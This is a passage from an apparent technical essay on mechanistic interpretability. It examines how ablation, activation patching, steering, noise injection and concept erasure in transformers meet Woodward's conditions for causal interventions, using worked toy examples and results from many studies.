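A researcher can misname the variable an edit changes even when the edit is flawless. Mueller and colleagues describe a model that may refuse a request because it represents the request as toxic, or because it has detected something that often accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. Suppose that every toxic prompt in an experiment mentions such a group and no harmless prompt does. The experiment then can't show which of the two variables is represented by a direction that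 separates the prompts, even if removing that direction stops the refusals. To tell them apart, the researcher needs harmless prompts that mention the groups and toxic prompts that do not. Mueller and colleagues list selectivity among the criteria for a good causal unit, meaning that the unit should explain the phenomenon of interest and as little else as possible. They report that studies seldom measure selectivity because they assume, without testing, that a small set of components that reproduces the behaviour will also be selective.

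## Setting the variable to a value

An edit that meets I1 changes X, but how much Y then changes depends on the value the edit gives X. When a researcher ablates an attention head in a transformer, later layers still receive some vector in its place, and the researcher chooses that vector. Researchers often describe an ablation as "removing" a component or "knocking it out", but these terms don't specify the value.

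### Edits that miss their variable

An edit can fail I1 by changing something other than the intended variable. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found working code that fails this way on GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve attention heads in each of its twelve layers. Each layer computes its heads' outputs separately, joins them end to end in one vector, and multiplies this vector by a matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. After the multiplication, every coordinate can contain contributions from every head. The code was meant to ablate one head, but it zeroed one twelfth of the coordinates after the multiplication, which removed a slice of the mixture of all twelve heads.

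Huang measured how much each of the model's 144 heads mattered for copying a repeated sequence of words, once with this faulty code and once with the slice zeroed before the multiplication. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. The faulty code does make a valid intervention on a slice of the layer's output, but nobody had a hypothesis about that slice.

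### One variable, three settings

Edits that change the right variable can still set it to different values. Suppose a component's output X is a single number, 4 on half of all prompts and 6 on the other half. A later layer computes Y = |X − 5|, so Y is 1 on every prompt. The three kinds of ablation then give three different results.

| Edit | X | Y | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 6 | 1 | |
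| Resample ablation | 4 or 6 | 1 | X's natural variation makes no difference to Y |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 0 | Some setting of X lowers Y |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 5 | Some setting of X raises Y |

All three edits can meet Woodward's four conditions, and their results don't conflict because each edit sets X to a different value. Woodward counts X as a cause of Y if *some* ideal intervention on X changes Y, so mean ablation and zero ablation each show that X is a cause. Resample ablation shows that differences in X between prompts have no effect on Y. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from resample ablation alone that X does not cause Y, or from zero ablation alone that X helps explain why the model treats some prompts differently from others.

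An average of natural values is not always a natural value. In the example, the average is 5, but X is never 5 on an unedited run.

If the later layer computed X − 5 instead, Y would be −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half. Resampling X would then flip Y's sign about half the time, showing that X's natural variation does matter in this case. Mean ablation would set Y to 0, and zero ablation would set it to −5.

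Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all such edits on one scale. They pair each prompt with a partner that should get the opposite answer. A component has dose +1 at its normal value, −1 at its value on the partner prompt, and 0 at the midpoint. For any replacement value v,

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where λ is the dose, m is the midpoint, and Δ is the partner's value minus the prompt's own value. In the example, take a prompt with X = 4 whose partner has X = 6. Mean ablation is a dose of 0, and zero ablation is a dose of +5. An edit that sounds like removing the signal multiplies it by five. On the partner prompt, zero ablation is a dose of −5, which reverses the signal and overshoots.

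Ahmad and colleagues tried a range of doses on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model they adjusted the one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict, and measured how the contributions of later components changed. Most of these responses were nearly linear at doses between −1 and +1. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9 per cent of the response's range. The responses levelled off at doses beyond −1. Where the response is linear, a researcher can work out from one ablation roughly what another would have shown. But the response may not be linear, even within the natural range. In the example, Y equals the absolute value of the dose, so the response is V-shaped.

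### What each value leaves in place

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes. Mean and resample ablation remove what varies across the chosen prompts and keep what those prompts share. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how this difference affects the search for circuits, the subsets of a network's components and connections that carry out some task. The paper uses a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program, so there should be no dispute about the correct circuit. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The model uses one of the network's connections only to get the positions of the tokens.

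These positions are the same for every input, so resampling the connection has no effect, but zeroing it breaks the program. Arthur Conmy and colleagues counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, then tested three search algorithms that relied on resampling. None recovered the full circuit. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to exclude connections that can be resampled without effect, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

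Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their main example is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name "Mary". They advise using zero ablation to find a circuit that includes the components for predicting that a name comes next, and mean ablation to find the part that then selects the right name. In a comment on the blog post with the same title as the paper, a reader objected that averaging over ordinary web text should work as well as zero ablation for finding the fuller circuit, and the respondent agreed. "Mean ablation" therefore specifies a value only if the researcher says which prompts were averaged.

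The choice of source prompts matters as much for patching. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models a list of sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence to label. They then patched in activations from a second prompt, which replaced one of the example sentences with one from the opposite class. In one model, patching part of the attention computation at the label tokens cut the correct label's lead in log-probability by 2.35. When the replacement sentence came from the same class, no patch moved the lead by more than 0.06. Comparing the two sources separates the effect of the sentence's class from the effect of its other properties.

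Resampling can also replace the right answer with a wrong one. Miller and colleagues studied a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, which is what random guessing would give. When they instead resampled the whole model from prompts about athletes in other sports, it was never right.

### Deleting information and inserting it

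*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced a distinction between two effects of replacing an activation. The replacement can delete information about the prompt that later layers need, and it can also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The inserted value may make the model treat the prompt like a different one, or it may clash with the network's other activations in a way that never occurred in training. Li and Janson want to know how well the model could do without a component, so they try to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

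They define a total ablation as one whose replacement value is independent of the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify. Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))].

Here M(x) is the model's ordinary output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output with the component set to a, L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E averages over prompts. No total ablation can do less average damage than setting the component to a*. A total ablation that uses a single constant cannot do less because a* is the best constant. One that draws the replacement at random does the average damage of the constants it draws, which cannot be lower than the minimum. Since a* contains no information about the individual prompt, any extra damage from another total ablation must come from spoofing. Li and Janson approximate a*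 by starting from the mean and improving it with gradient descent.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11 per cent of the damage done by zero ablation, 18 per cent of that done by resample ablation and 33 per cent of that done by mean ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, most of what the older methods measure is spoofing. The choice of method also affected how circuits compared. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation (which takes the replacement from a matched prompt with different names), a search algorithm found circuits that were smaller than the one researchers had identified by hand and did 84 to 85 per cent less damage. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-made one did only 29 per cent less damage than it. The hand-made circuit may have looked poor mainly because of the replacement values that the older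 methods inserted.

In the |X − 5| example, the optimal constant is either 4 or 6, and the damage is zero. Zero is the right answer to Li and Janson's question, because the later layer needs no information about the prompt from X. X can still be a cause of Y even though the damage is zero.

The fitted constant, however, can carry information about the task, such as a bias towards outputting names, even though it cannot carry information about a particular prompt. When a researcher tests a circuit by fitting constants for everything outside it, those constants may therefore produce some of the performance attributed to the circuit. A low damage score shows only that the circuit suffices when everything else is set to well-chosen constants, not that it suffices alone.

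Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, treat the insertion of information as evidence instead of contamination. They compared zeroing a component's output with replacing it with the same component's output on another prompt. GPT-2 small completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When they replaced the first MLP's output with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions. Across their fact-recall prompts, this MLP ranked ninth of 24 components by zero ablation but first by their swap-based measure.

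Guo and colleagues then chose source prompts that had the same subject as the base prompt, or the same relation (such as "is a citizen of"). On their scale, the effect of swapping this MLP was 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 when only the relation differed and 0.081 when only the subject differed. The MLP's output at this position therefore mostly carries information about the relation to later layers. Optimal ablation measures how much the model relies on information from a component. It would miss much of this effect because it replaces the component's output with the constant that disrupts later computation least.

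### How often ablations disagree

If the choice of value changes what an ablation tests, a circuit may pass under one ablation and fail under another. Miller and colleagues found this in several published circuits. In the original work on the IOI circuit, mean-ablating everything outside the circuit preserved 87 per cent of the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. Resampling gave systematically lower scores. Ablating connections between heads instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100 per cent when the ablation took the circuit's token positions into account.

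Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, kept the circuits fixed and changed only the ablation. They altered published circuits to produce many of equal size, then checked whether the usual score was higher for the circuit that better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. On a task where the model must give a year later than a given one, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4 per cent of pairs under resample ablation, 6.2 per cent under mean ablation and 53.4 per cent under zero ablation. But when they compared the original IOI circuit with altered versions, the worse circuit scored higher in 33.9 per cent of pairs under mean ablation and only 3.9 per cent under zero ablation. Geng and colleagues judged which circuit was better by its performance under resampling, which favours resample ablation. However, they used the same standard throughout, so it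 cannot explain why the rankings change so much between ablations.

The conclusions of two other papers depend on the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads, which matter mainly when other heads fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with means. Ranking them by ablating heads in combination scored at least 0.94 with every replacement value tried. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits had a small advantage on the band of inputs they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation. It also disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation reduced the larger models' accuracy to 2 per cent or less, which left almost no room for an advantage to show.

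In some experiments, however, zero and mean ablation had similar effects. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated circuits for six tasks in five models and measured the loss of accuracy. The correlation between the losses under zero and mean ablation was 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLPs, and 0.80 or 0.86 for circuits made of single neurons, depending on how the circuits were found. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads that matter for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 41 per cent under zero ablation and 36 per cent under mean ablation, while performance on general tasks fell by 1 per cent under either.

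Zero and mean ablation may therefore give much the same answer when testing whether disabling a large or important part of a network ruins its performance. However, neither of these comparisons included resampling. In the |X − 5| example, zero and mean ablation also both indicate that X matters, and only resampling shows that X's natural variation doesn't matter.

### Why patching and ablation come apart

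Researchers often patch a component to see whether it is sufficient to change an answer, and ablate it to see whether it is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that in a simple model these two tests depend on different quantities.

Suppose that two components each contribute a number to a score, and the model answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. On the source prompt each contributes 1, so the score is 2 and the answer is "yes". On the base prompt each contributes −0.5, so the score is −1 and the answer is "no". Patching either component from the source into the base raises the score to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which changes the answer to "yes". Zeroing either component in the base raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer remains "no".

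In general, let αᵢ(s) and αᵢ(b) be the strength of component i on the source and base prompts, and let βᵢ be the weight that the score gives it. Then:

- Patching changes the score by βᵢ(αᵢ(s) − αᵢ(b)), which depends on the contrast between the prompts.
- Ablation changes it by −βᵢαᵢ(b), which depends on the component's level on the base prompt.

The effect of patching a component doesn't limit the effect of zeroing it, or vice versa. If a component contributes −3 on both prompts, patching it from one to the other does nothing, but zeroing it raises the score by 3 and may well flip the answer.

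Khemais's ablations edit the network's weights rather than its activations. He proves that, for a single component, the two kinds of edit give identical values everywhere downstream when they remove the same directions, so his theorem also applies to zero ablation of activations. Both of his formulas have the form βᵢ(x′ − x), where x is the component's normal value and x′ is its replacement. Patching uses the source prompt's value for x′, and zero ablation uses 0. Mean ablation would use the average, so it would measure a contrast with the typical prompt. The dissociation also results from the choice of value.

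A patch can have a large effect and an ablation a small one even without later layers compensating for the damage, which is the explanation researchers often suspect. This happens in the two-component example, where the components only add. Khemais found the same pattern in a small transformer trained to look up values by key, where patching one MLP flipped 85 per cent of answers, but ablating it left 57 per cent of the relevant answers correct. The theorem assumes that components add up, but in a real transformer ablating a head also changes what later MLPs compute. Across 39 ablations in his trained networks, the model's predictions grew less accurate as this interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

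### Noise

Some edits do not set X to a chosen value at all. The best-known case is the form of causal tracing that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where a model stores facts. To hide the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", they added random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. They then restored one component's activation from an ordinary run and measured how much of the probability of "Paris" came back. The restoration sets a definite value. The noise gives

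z′ = z(b) + ε,

where z(b) is the normal embedding and ε is a new random vector on each run.

The researcher does not choose the value of z′ in each run, and it still depends on z(b). Adding noise therefore does not fix the embedding at any value, and the average result is taken over values centred on the normal one. Steering also starts from the normal value, but shifts it by a fixed amount. Resample ablation is random too, but each run sets X to a value that some prompt naturally produces and that does not depend on the base prompt. Averaging over these runs gives the average Y we would see if X took its natural values regardless of the prompt. Drawing a completely new value from a Gaussian distribution, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does in one of its tests, also sets X on each run.

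Li and Janson class the method as a partial ablation because the noisy embedding still contains the original. On a set of facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the average probability of the right answer was 30.6 per cent normally, 12.3 per cent with noise, and 8.7 per cent when a fitted constant replaced the subject. The constant also showed more sharply where the fact re-entered the computation. Restoring the best group of five attention layers at the final token recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, against at most 20.2 per cent with noise, while restoring a range of middle layers recovered almost nothing. The sharper result is not necessarily more accurate, since nobody knows independently where the model stores these facts.

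Mechanistic Validity's *A04 — Woodward Interventionism*, a guide to testing claims about networks, cites Woodward in recommending adding noise at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times a component's standard deviation. It treats a smooth, steadily growing effect as a sign that the causal relationship is invariant, meaning it holds across a range of interventions. It treats an effect that changes direction as a sign of fragility or confounding, and disagreement between ablation methods as a violation of invariance.

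The |X − 5| example contradicts all of this. Nothing confounds the relationship between X and Y, and one equation holds under every intervention, yet Y falls and then rises as X increases, and the three ablations give different results. X has a standard deviation of 1, and at the four noise levels the average of Y is about 1.01, 1.17, 1.79 and 3.29. This smooth rise would pass the recommended noise test, but it would not show that Y drops to 0 when X is 5, or that switching X between its two natural values leaves Y unchanged. To learn either fact, a researcher has to set X to particular values and report which ones.

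## Cutting the variable off from its other causes

Woodward's second condition, I2, requires X to depend on the intervention alone. This rules out an edit that gives X a definite value on every prompt but still lets the prompt influence that value.

Overwriting a site meets this condition exactly for that site, because later components receive only the new value. Steering keeps the computed value and adds to it. Suppose X is the part of an activation that lies along some direction, and it is 2 on one prompt and 6 on another. Adding the same amount to both leaves them 4 apart, so X still depends on the prompt.

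| Edit | X on the first prompt | X on the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 |
| Add 4 (steering) | 6 | 10 |
| Double | 4 | 12 |
| Set to 6 (clamping) | 6 | 6 |

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats addition and clamping as alternative ways to steer a model, but only clamping meets I2. After the addition, X still differs by 4 between the prompts. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) multiply activations by learned factors. This also leaves X dependent on the prompt, unless the factor is 0, which makes the edit a zero ablation.

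All these edits follow the rule X′ = rX + k, where r is the share of the old value that the edit keeps. Addition has r = 1 and clamping has r = 0. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) computes the steering strength from the current activation with a learned linear formula, so training could produce any r. The formula can also use other parts of the activation, which then become new causes of the edited X. Only an edit with r = 0 and a fixed k satisfies I2 as Woodward worded it in 2003. Steering is therefore a soft intervention and satisfies only the looser version of the condition that Weslake adopts.

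### What soft interventions can establish

Eberhardt and Scheines (2006), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, compare hard and soft interventions. A hard intervention replaces P(X | parents of X) with P(X | I). A soft one replaces it with P(X | parents of X, I), so the parents still influence X. In their example, assigning people's incomes at random would cut income off from education and family background. Giving people an extra $10,000 a year would not, because those factors would still affect income.

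A soft intervention therefore gives less protection against hidden common causes. If education improves both income and health, the two remain correlated after everyone's income has risen, even if income does not affect health. The experimenter can still test for an effect by giving the $10,000 to a random half of the people and comparing their health with that of the other half. As Eberhardt and Scheines point out, if X did not affect Y, then I and Y would not be associated, even with a hidden common cause of X and Y. Economists use similar reasoning when they look for an "instrumental variable", an outside influence on X that affects Y only through X.

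Soft interventions also have the advantage of leaving the causal structure in place to study. Suppose a system has 16 variables with no hidden common causes, and an experimenter wants to learn which ones cause which. If each experiment can change several variables at once, hard interventions may require five experiments, while soft ones require only one. However, the single experiment needs more data because it relies on more statistical tests.

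In rare cases a soft intervention reveals a cause that hard ones miss. Eberhardt, in *Direct Cause*, constructs an example in which C affects E both directly and through M, and a hidden variable H affects both M and E. In certain circumstances, switching C on directly lowers the probability of E from 0.80 to 0.65 if H = 1, but raises it from 0.80 to 0.90 if H = 0. H is 1 with probability 0.4, so the average change is

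0.4 × (−0.15) + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.

Hard interventions on C, M and E never change these odds, so they don't reveal the direct effect. A soft intervention on M can reveal it, because M still depends on H. If the intervention makes M slightly more likely when H = 1, H = 1 becomes more common among cases where M occurs, and the two changes no longer cancel.

Eberhardt concludes that Woodward has to choose between a definition of cause that matches what experiments can detect and one that is easy to apply. Admitting soft interventions would make it harder to say when two experimenters have performed the same intervention. Two hard interventions are the same if they give X the same value or the same distribution of values, but there is no equally clear standard for soft ones. Steering has this problem too, since adding 4 to X can give 6 on one prompt and 10 on another.

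Bareinboim's *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions* combines observations with soft experiments to recover causal structure when there are hidden common causes and nobody knows which variables the experiments changed. People who edit networks seldom need this method, because they know which site they changed and the code specifies how the network's components connect.

### Running the same prompt twice

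A researcher can also run a network on the same prompt with and without an edit. Nobody can observe the same person in the same year both with and without the extra $10,000, so an experimenter studying people has to compare groups. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* notes that a fixed input and a fixed edit determine every activation and the output. The researcher can also record X in both runs and compare the change in Y with a known change in X.

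Comparing steered and unsteered runs on the same prompt removes the confounding that soft interventions otherwise leave in place. Suppose X is 2 on one prompt and 6 on another, and X has no effect on Y. Some other feature of the prompts makes Y equal 1 on the first and 3 on the second. Adding 4 to X raises it to 6 and 10 but leaves Y at 1 and 3, so a higher X still goes with a higher Y across the steered runs. Within each prompt, however, the edit changes X by 4 and Y by 0, which correctly indicates that X has no effect on Y.

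On a single prompt, steering and clamping can be equivalent. Adding 4 to the first prompt's X gives 6, and so does clamping X to 6, so every later layer receives the same numbers and computes the same output. I2 distinguishes the two edits by what they would do on other prompts. Steering's failure to meet I2 therefore doesn't weaken the claim that raising X from 2 to 6 changed the output on this prompt.

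The failure matters when researchers pool prompts. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever X is at least 8. Adding 4 makes it refuse the second prompt but not the first, and a report that "steering by 4 causes refusal half the time" doesn't show the threshold. The same steering strength would produce more refusals on prompts where X was already high. To learn how Y depends on X, the researcher can clamp X to several values or record the value X reaches in each steered run.

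The pairing of edited and unedited runs also weakens as the model writes. Once the runs produce different words, they continue from different texts, and X may differ between them for that reason as well. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) had this problem in conversations where the edit was active from the first turn, because the edit changed some first answers. Its comparisons use only questions that the model first answered correctly both with and without the edit.

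### Concepts that later layers write again

I2 is harder to meet when X is a concept that the model represents at many layers. Suppose the residual stream carries a concept along a direction v, and four successive layers add 1, 2, 3 and 2 along it, so the running total is 1, 3, 6 and then 8. A researcher who removes the part along v after the second layer sets the total to 0 there. If the edit does not change what the last two layers add, they still bring the final total to 5. The edit is a hard intervention on the stream after layer two, but not on the concept's final value, because the last two layers still contribute to it.

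Addition, unlike removal, doesn't need to be repeated at every layer. If the researcher adds 4 after the second layer, the total becomes 7, then 10 and 12, because the residual stream carries the extra 4 forward. This is a reason to remove a direction at every layer but add it at only one, as *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) does.

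Later work has copied this form of ablation. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* removes the capitulation direction at three points in each layer, namely the input, between the attention step and the MLP, and the output. The middle removal prevents the MLP from reading what attention has just written along that direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) found a direction at layer 40 of an 80-layer model linked to a behaviour it calls derailing, and removed it at all 80 layers. Derailed responses fell from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the experiment, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead gave counts of 19 and 23.

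The ablation removed that direction completely, but some derailing survived, which may have other causes. The model may also encode the same concept along a somewhat different direction at layer 20 or layer 70, in which case removing the layer-40 direction everywhere would not remove the concept everywhere. Ablation at every layer satisfies I2 for the coordinate along v, but satisfies it for the concept only if the model encodes the concept along v at every layer.

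Results for sentiment are similar. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) removed a sentiment direction at every token and every layer of Pythia-2.8b while it classified film reviews that it had classified correctly without the edit. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent (guessing would give about 50), and the gap between the logits of the two answers shrank by 71 per cent. Removing random directions changed each measure by less than 1 per cent.

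Tigges and colleagues also edited a single layer of a smaller model, Pythia-1.4b. They replaced the part of the activation along the sentiment direction with its value from a review of the opposite sentiment, which reversed the answer 53.5 per cent of the time. So an edit at one layer can have a large effect even though later layers can restore the original sentiment. But because this experiment used a different model and inserted the opposite value, whereas the ablation inserted zero, it does not show how much of the ablation's effect a single layer would have produced.

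A small effect at one layer is harder to interpret. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits refusal in the chat model Gemma-2-9B-IT into two directions, one for harmful requests and one for self-referential prompts. Removing the harmful-request direction at layer 9 raised compliance with harmful requests by only 0.05, while removing the other direction there had an effect of 0.35 on self-referential prompts. The harmful-request direction began to matter at layer 20. Perhaps the model had not yet written anything along this direction by layer 9, or perhaps later layers restored what the edit removed. Measuring the activation along the direction before the edit, and again at layer 20 of the edited run, would help distinguish these explanations.

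Several layers can also read the same information separately. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies a model that often uses a name as a shortcut to an answer, and blocks the attention connections that carry the name. Blocking them in layer 16 alone lowered the rate of shortcuts by 41.2 points, the most for any single layer. Blocking them in a window of four layers had a larger effect, because several layers each retrieved part of the information from the name.

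### When the edit reaches the output

When editing one layer is not enough, editing all of them can make the result trivial. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, with the answers shuffled among the examples. They then patched in activations from a prompt with the answers correctly matched. Replacing the whole activation at the last token in one early layer produced less than 2 per cent of the gain from replacing it in that layer and every later one.

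Patching every later layer must work, however, because the patch replaces the final layer's activation at the last token, from which the model computes the logits. This cuts that activation off from all its usual causes. The patch is useful for estimating the largest gain one might expect, but it provides no evidence about what any earlier layer does. Removing a single direction at every layer is less drastic, since the model still computes the rest of the activation. Even so, if the direction itself raises the logit for a word such as "sorry", removing it at the final layer lowers that logit whether or not the earlier layers represent refusal along it.

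The one-layer patch may also have failed for more than one reason. Later layers could still attend to the shuffled examples at earlier token positions, so the old causes of the task representation were still active. Shih and colleagues note that the model may instead represent the task elsewhere or construct the representation later. By contrast, steering at the same layer recovered 54 per cent of the yardstick gain in a Qwen model and 82 per cent in a Llama model. But the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median difference between the activations on the two kinds of prompt, and they had almost no effect when Shih and colleagues shortened them to that length. A large steering vector may therefore change the answer without setting the concept to a value it would normally have.

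In another experiment, an edit at one layer did replace the old value. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They edited the activation at the token where the model had just written the bit, so that the activation encoded the opposite value while the text stayed the same. They checked whether the model applied the next move to the new bit or the old one.

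The model's next answer followed the edited bit 80 per cent of the time in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another. With edits of the same kind in random directions, the figure was about 2 per cent. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had not just pushed the model towards a fixed reply. The old moves were still in the prompt, and the model could in principle have worked out the bit again from them, but it mostly didn't. Whether a single edit cuts a concept off from its other causes therefore depends on how the model computes the later steps, which can be tested in a task with a known rule.

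### Erasing what a probe can read

Concept erasure aims to remove a concept from an activation completely. One way to test this is to train a new probe on the edited activations and check whether it can still predict the concept. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) applied this test to the common practice of removing only the direction a linear probe finds. The experiments used small networks, some of them transformers, on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's chance-adjusted accuracy was within 0.02 of the old probe's.

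Jiang explains this with an activation that stores a fact y twice, h = (y, y). If the first probe reads the first coordinate, zeroing that coordinate gives (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The network's performance collapses if later layers read the first coordinate, but doesn't change if they read the second. In both cases the edited activation still depends on y, so the edit does not satisfy I2 with respect to y.

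Jiang concludes that neither result shows whether the model needed y. That is right for y, but the edit is still a hard intervention on the first coordinate, so a collapse shows that this coordinate is a cause of the answer, which may be all the researcher wanted to know. Finding no effect is more misleading, because it can look like evidence that the model does not use y when it is reading y from the other copy.

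Iterative nullspace projection deals with extra copies by removing directions until no new linear probe does better than chance. When Jiang removed all these directions from two pretrained models, they lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy. Deleting many directions can do damage by itself, but removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by less than 3 per cent. In one of the models, removing a single direction had lowered accuracy on one task by only 0.02 per cent, whereas removing the full set eliminated nearly all of it.

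Repeated projection still guarantees only that linear probes fail, and networks can also perform non-linear operations. Suppose a concept is absent when a coordinate is −1 or 1 and present when it is −3 or 3, with all four values equally common. The average is 0 in both cases, so a logistic probe, the usual linear kind, performs at chance. Nullspace projection would stop without removing this coordinate. But an MLP can easily compute the coordinate's absolute value, which is 1 when the concept is absent and 3 when it is present. Jiang leaves open how to remove such non-linear information.

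In this example, the next layer could write the absolute value back into the residual stream along a new direction, where a linear probe would detect it. Testing for erasure only at the edited layer would miss this. Fitting new probes at later layers of the edited run would detect it, and would also detect concepts that the model recomputes from copies at other token positions. A successful probe there would show that the concept is available again, but not that the model uses it.

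## Effects that bypass the variable

An edit can set X to a definite value and cut it off from its other causes, yet still change Y partly by a route that bypasses X. Woodward's third condition, I3, rules this out by requiring every path from the intervention to Y to pass through X. In the drug trial, the forbidden route ran through the patients' expectations, and in a network it would run through another feature that the edit changes along with X. Later parts of a network often react when a researcher disables an earlier part, and this harmless reaction is easy to mistake for such a route.

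### When later layers compensate

In GPT-2 small, three attention heads called name movers write the correct name to the output in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating all three lowers the correct name's lead over the incorrect one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight backup heads make up for much of the loss by raising their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers ablated the name movers but held the backup heads at their usual outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

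This compensation doesn't violate I3, because the edit affects the backups through X. It changes the name movers' outputs, which change the backups, which then affect the answer. Similarly, if someone opens a window and the thermostat turns up the heating, the room may stay warm, but the open window still caused the heating to come on. The name movers likewise have a large direct effect and a small total effect, and a small total effect doesn't mean the intervention was bad.

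In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts. They resample-ablated one layer's attention or MLP step, then compared the later layers' direct effects on the top answer's logit with and without the edit. At middle layers, compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual, and the rest from late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit but lowered it less after the edit. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that disables random units, so dropout cannot explain the compensation.

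Ablating a component can leave the output unchanged in two ways, self-repair and erasure. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the component's contribution, normally 1, and f is a later layer's contribution. In self-repair, f is 0 when x is 1 but becomes 1 when an ablation sets x to 0, so y stays at 1. In erasure, f always equals −x, so y is 0 before and after the ablation. The total effect of x is zero in both cases, but the later layer takes on a new role only in self-repair.

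Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent repair is mostly the release of opposition already present in the unedited model. They tested 81 neurons and other directions downstream of the neurons that carried the true-or-false verdict. Of these, 68 responded reliably, 52 by moving against the upstream signal and 16 by moving with it. This ratio may not be typical, because they chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. One neuron in Llama-3-8B normally lowered the verdict by 0.10 logits, but raised it by 0.25 after they weakened and then reversed the signal. The model's weights alone partly predicted the strength of these responses, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Whether the later component was already active matters for describing what it does in the unedited network, but not for I3, because the component responds to X either way.

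Compensation for ablating a single head is less regular. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, resample-ablated individual heads in several models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and some ablations raised the correct token's logit. A few of the thousands of neurons in the last MLP often accounted for much of the repair, but which neurons did so varied by prompt.

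Some of the repair needs no later head or neuron, because it comes from the final normalisation. If an ablation changes the size of the residual stream from S to S′, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2 per cent change in size makes good almost two-fifths of the damage. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the stream shrank 91 per cent of the time under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and always under zero ablation.

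It is unclear how much of all self-repair comes from normalisation. Rushing and Nanda offer about 30 per cent as a rough indication, but they describe it as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and of the self-repair in another. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked to normalisation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backup heads kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance when the researchers froze normalisation. These figures come from different edits and measures, so they don't directly conflict. Removing a head's output often shrinks the residual stream, whereas Ahmad and colleagues swapped a signal for its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shrink it.

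### Isolating one route

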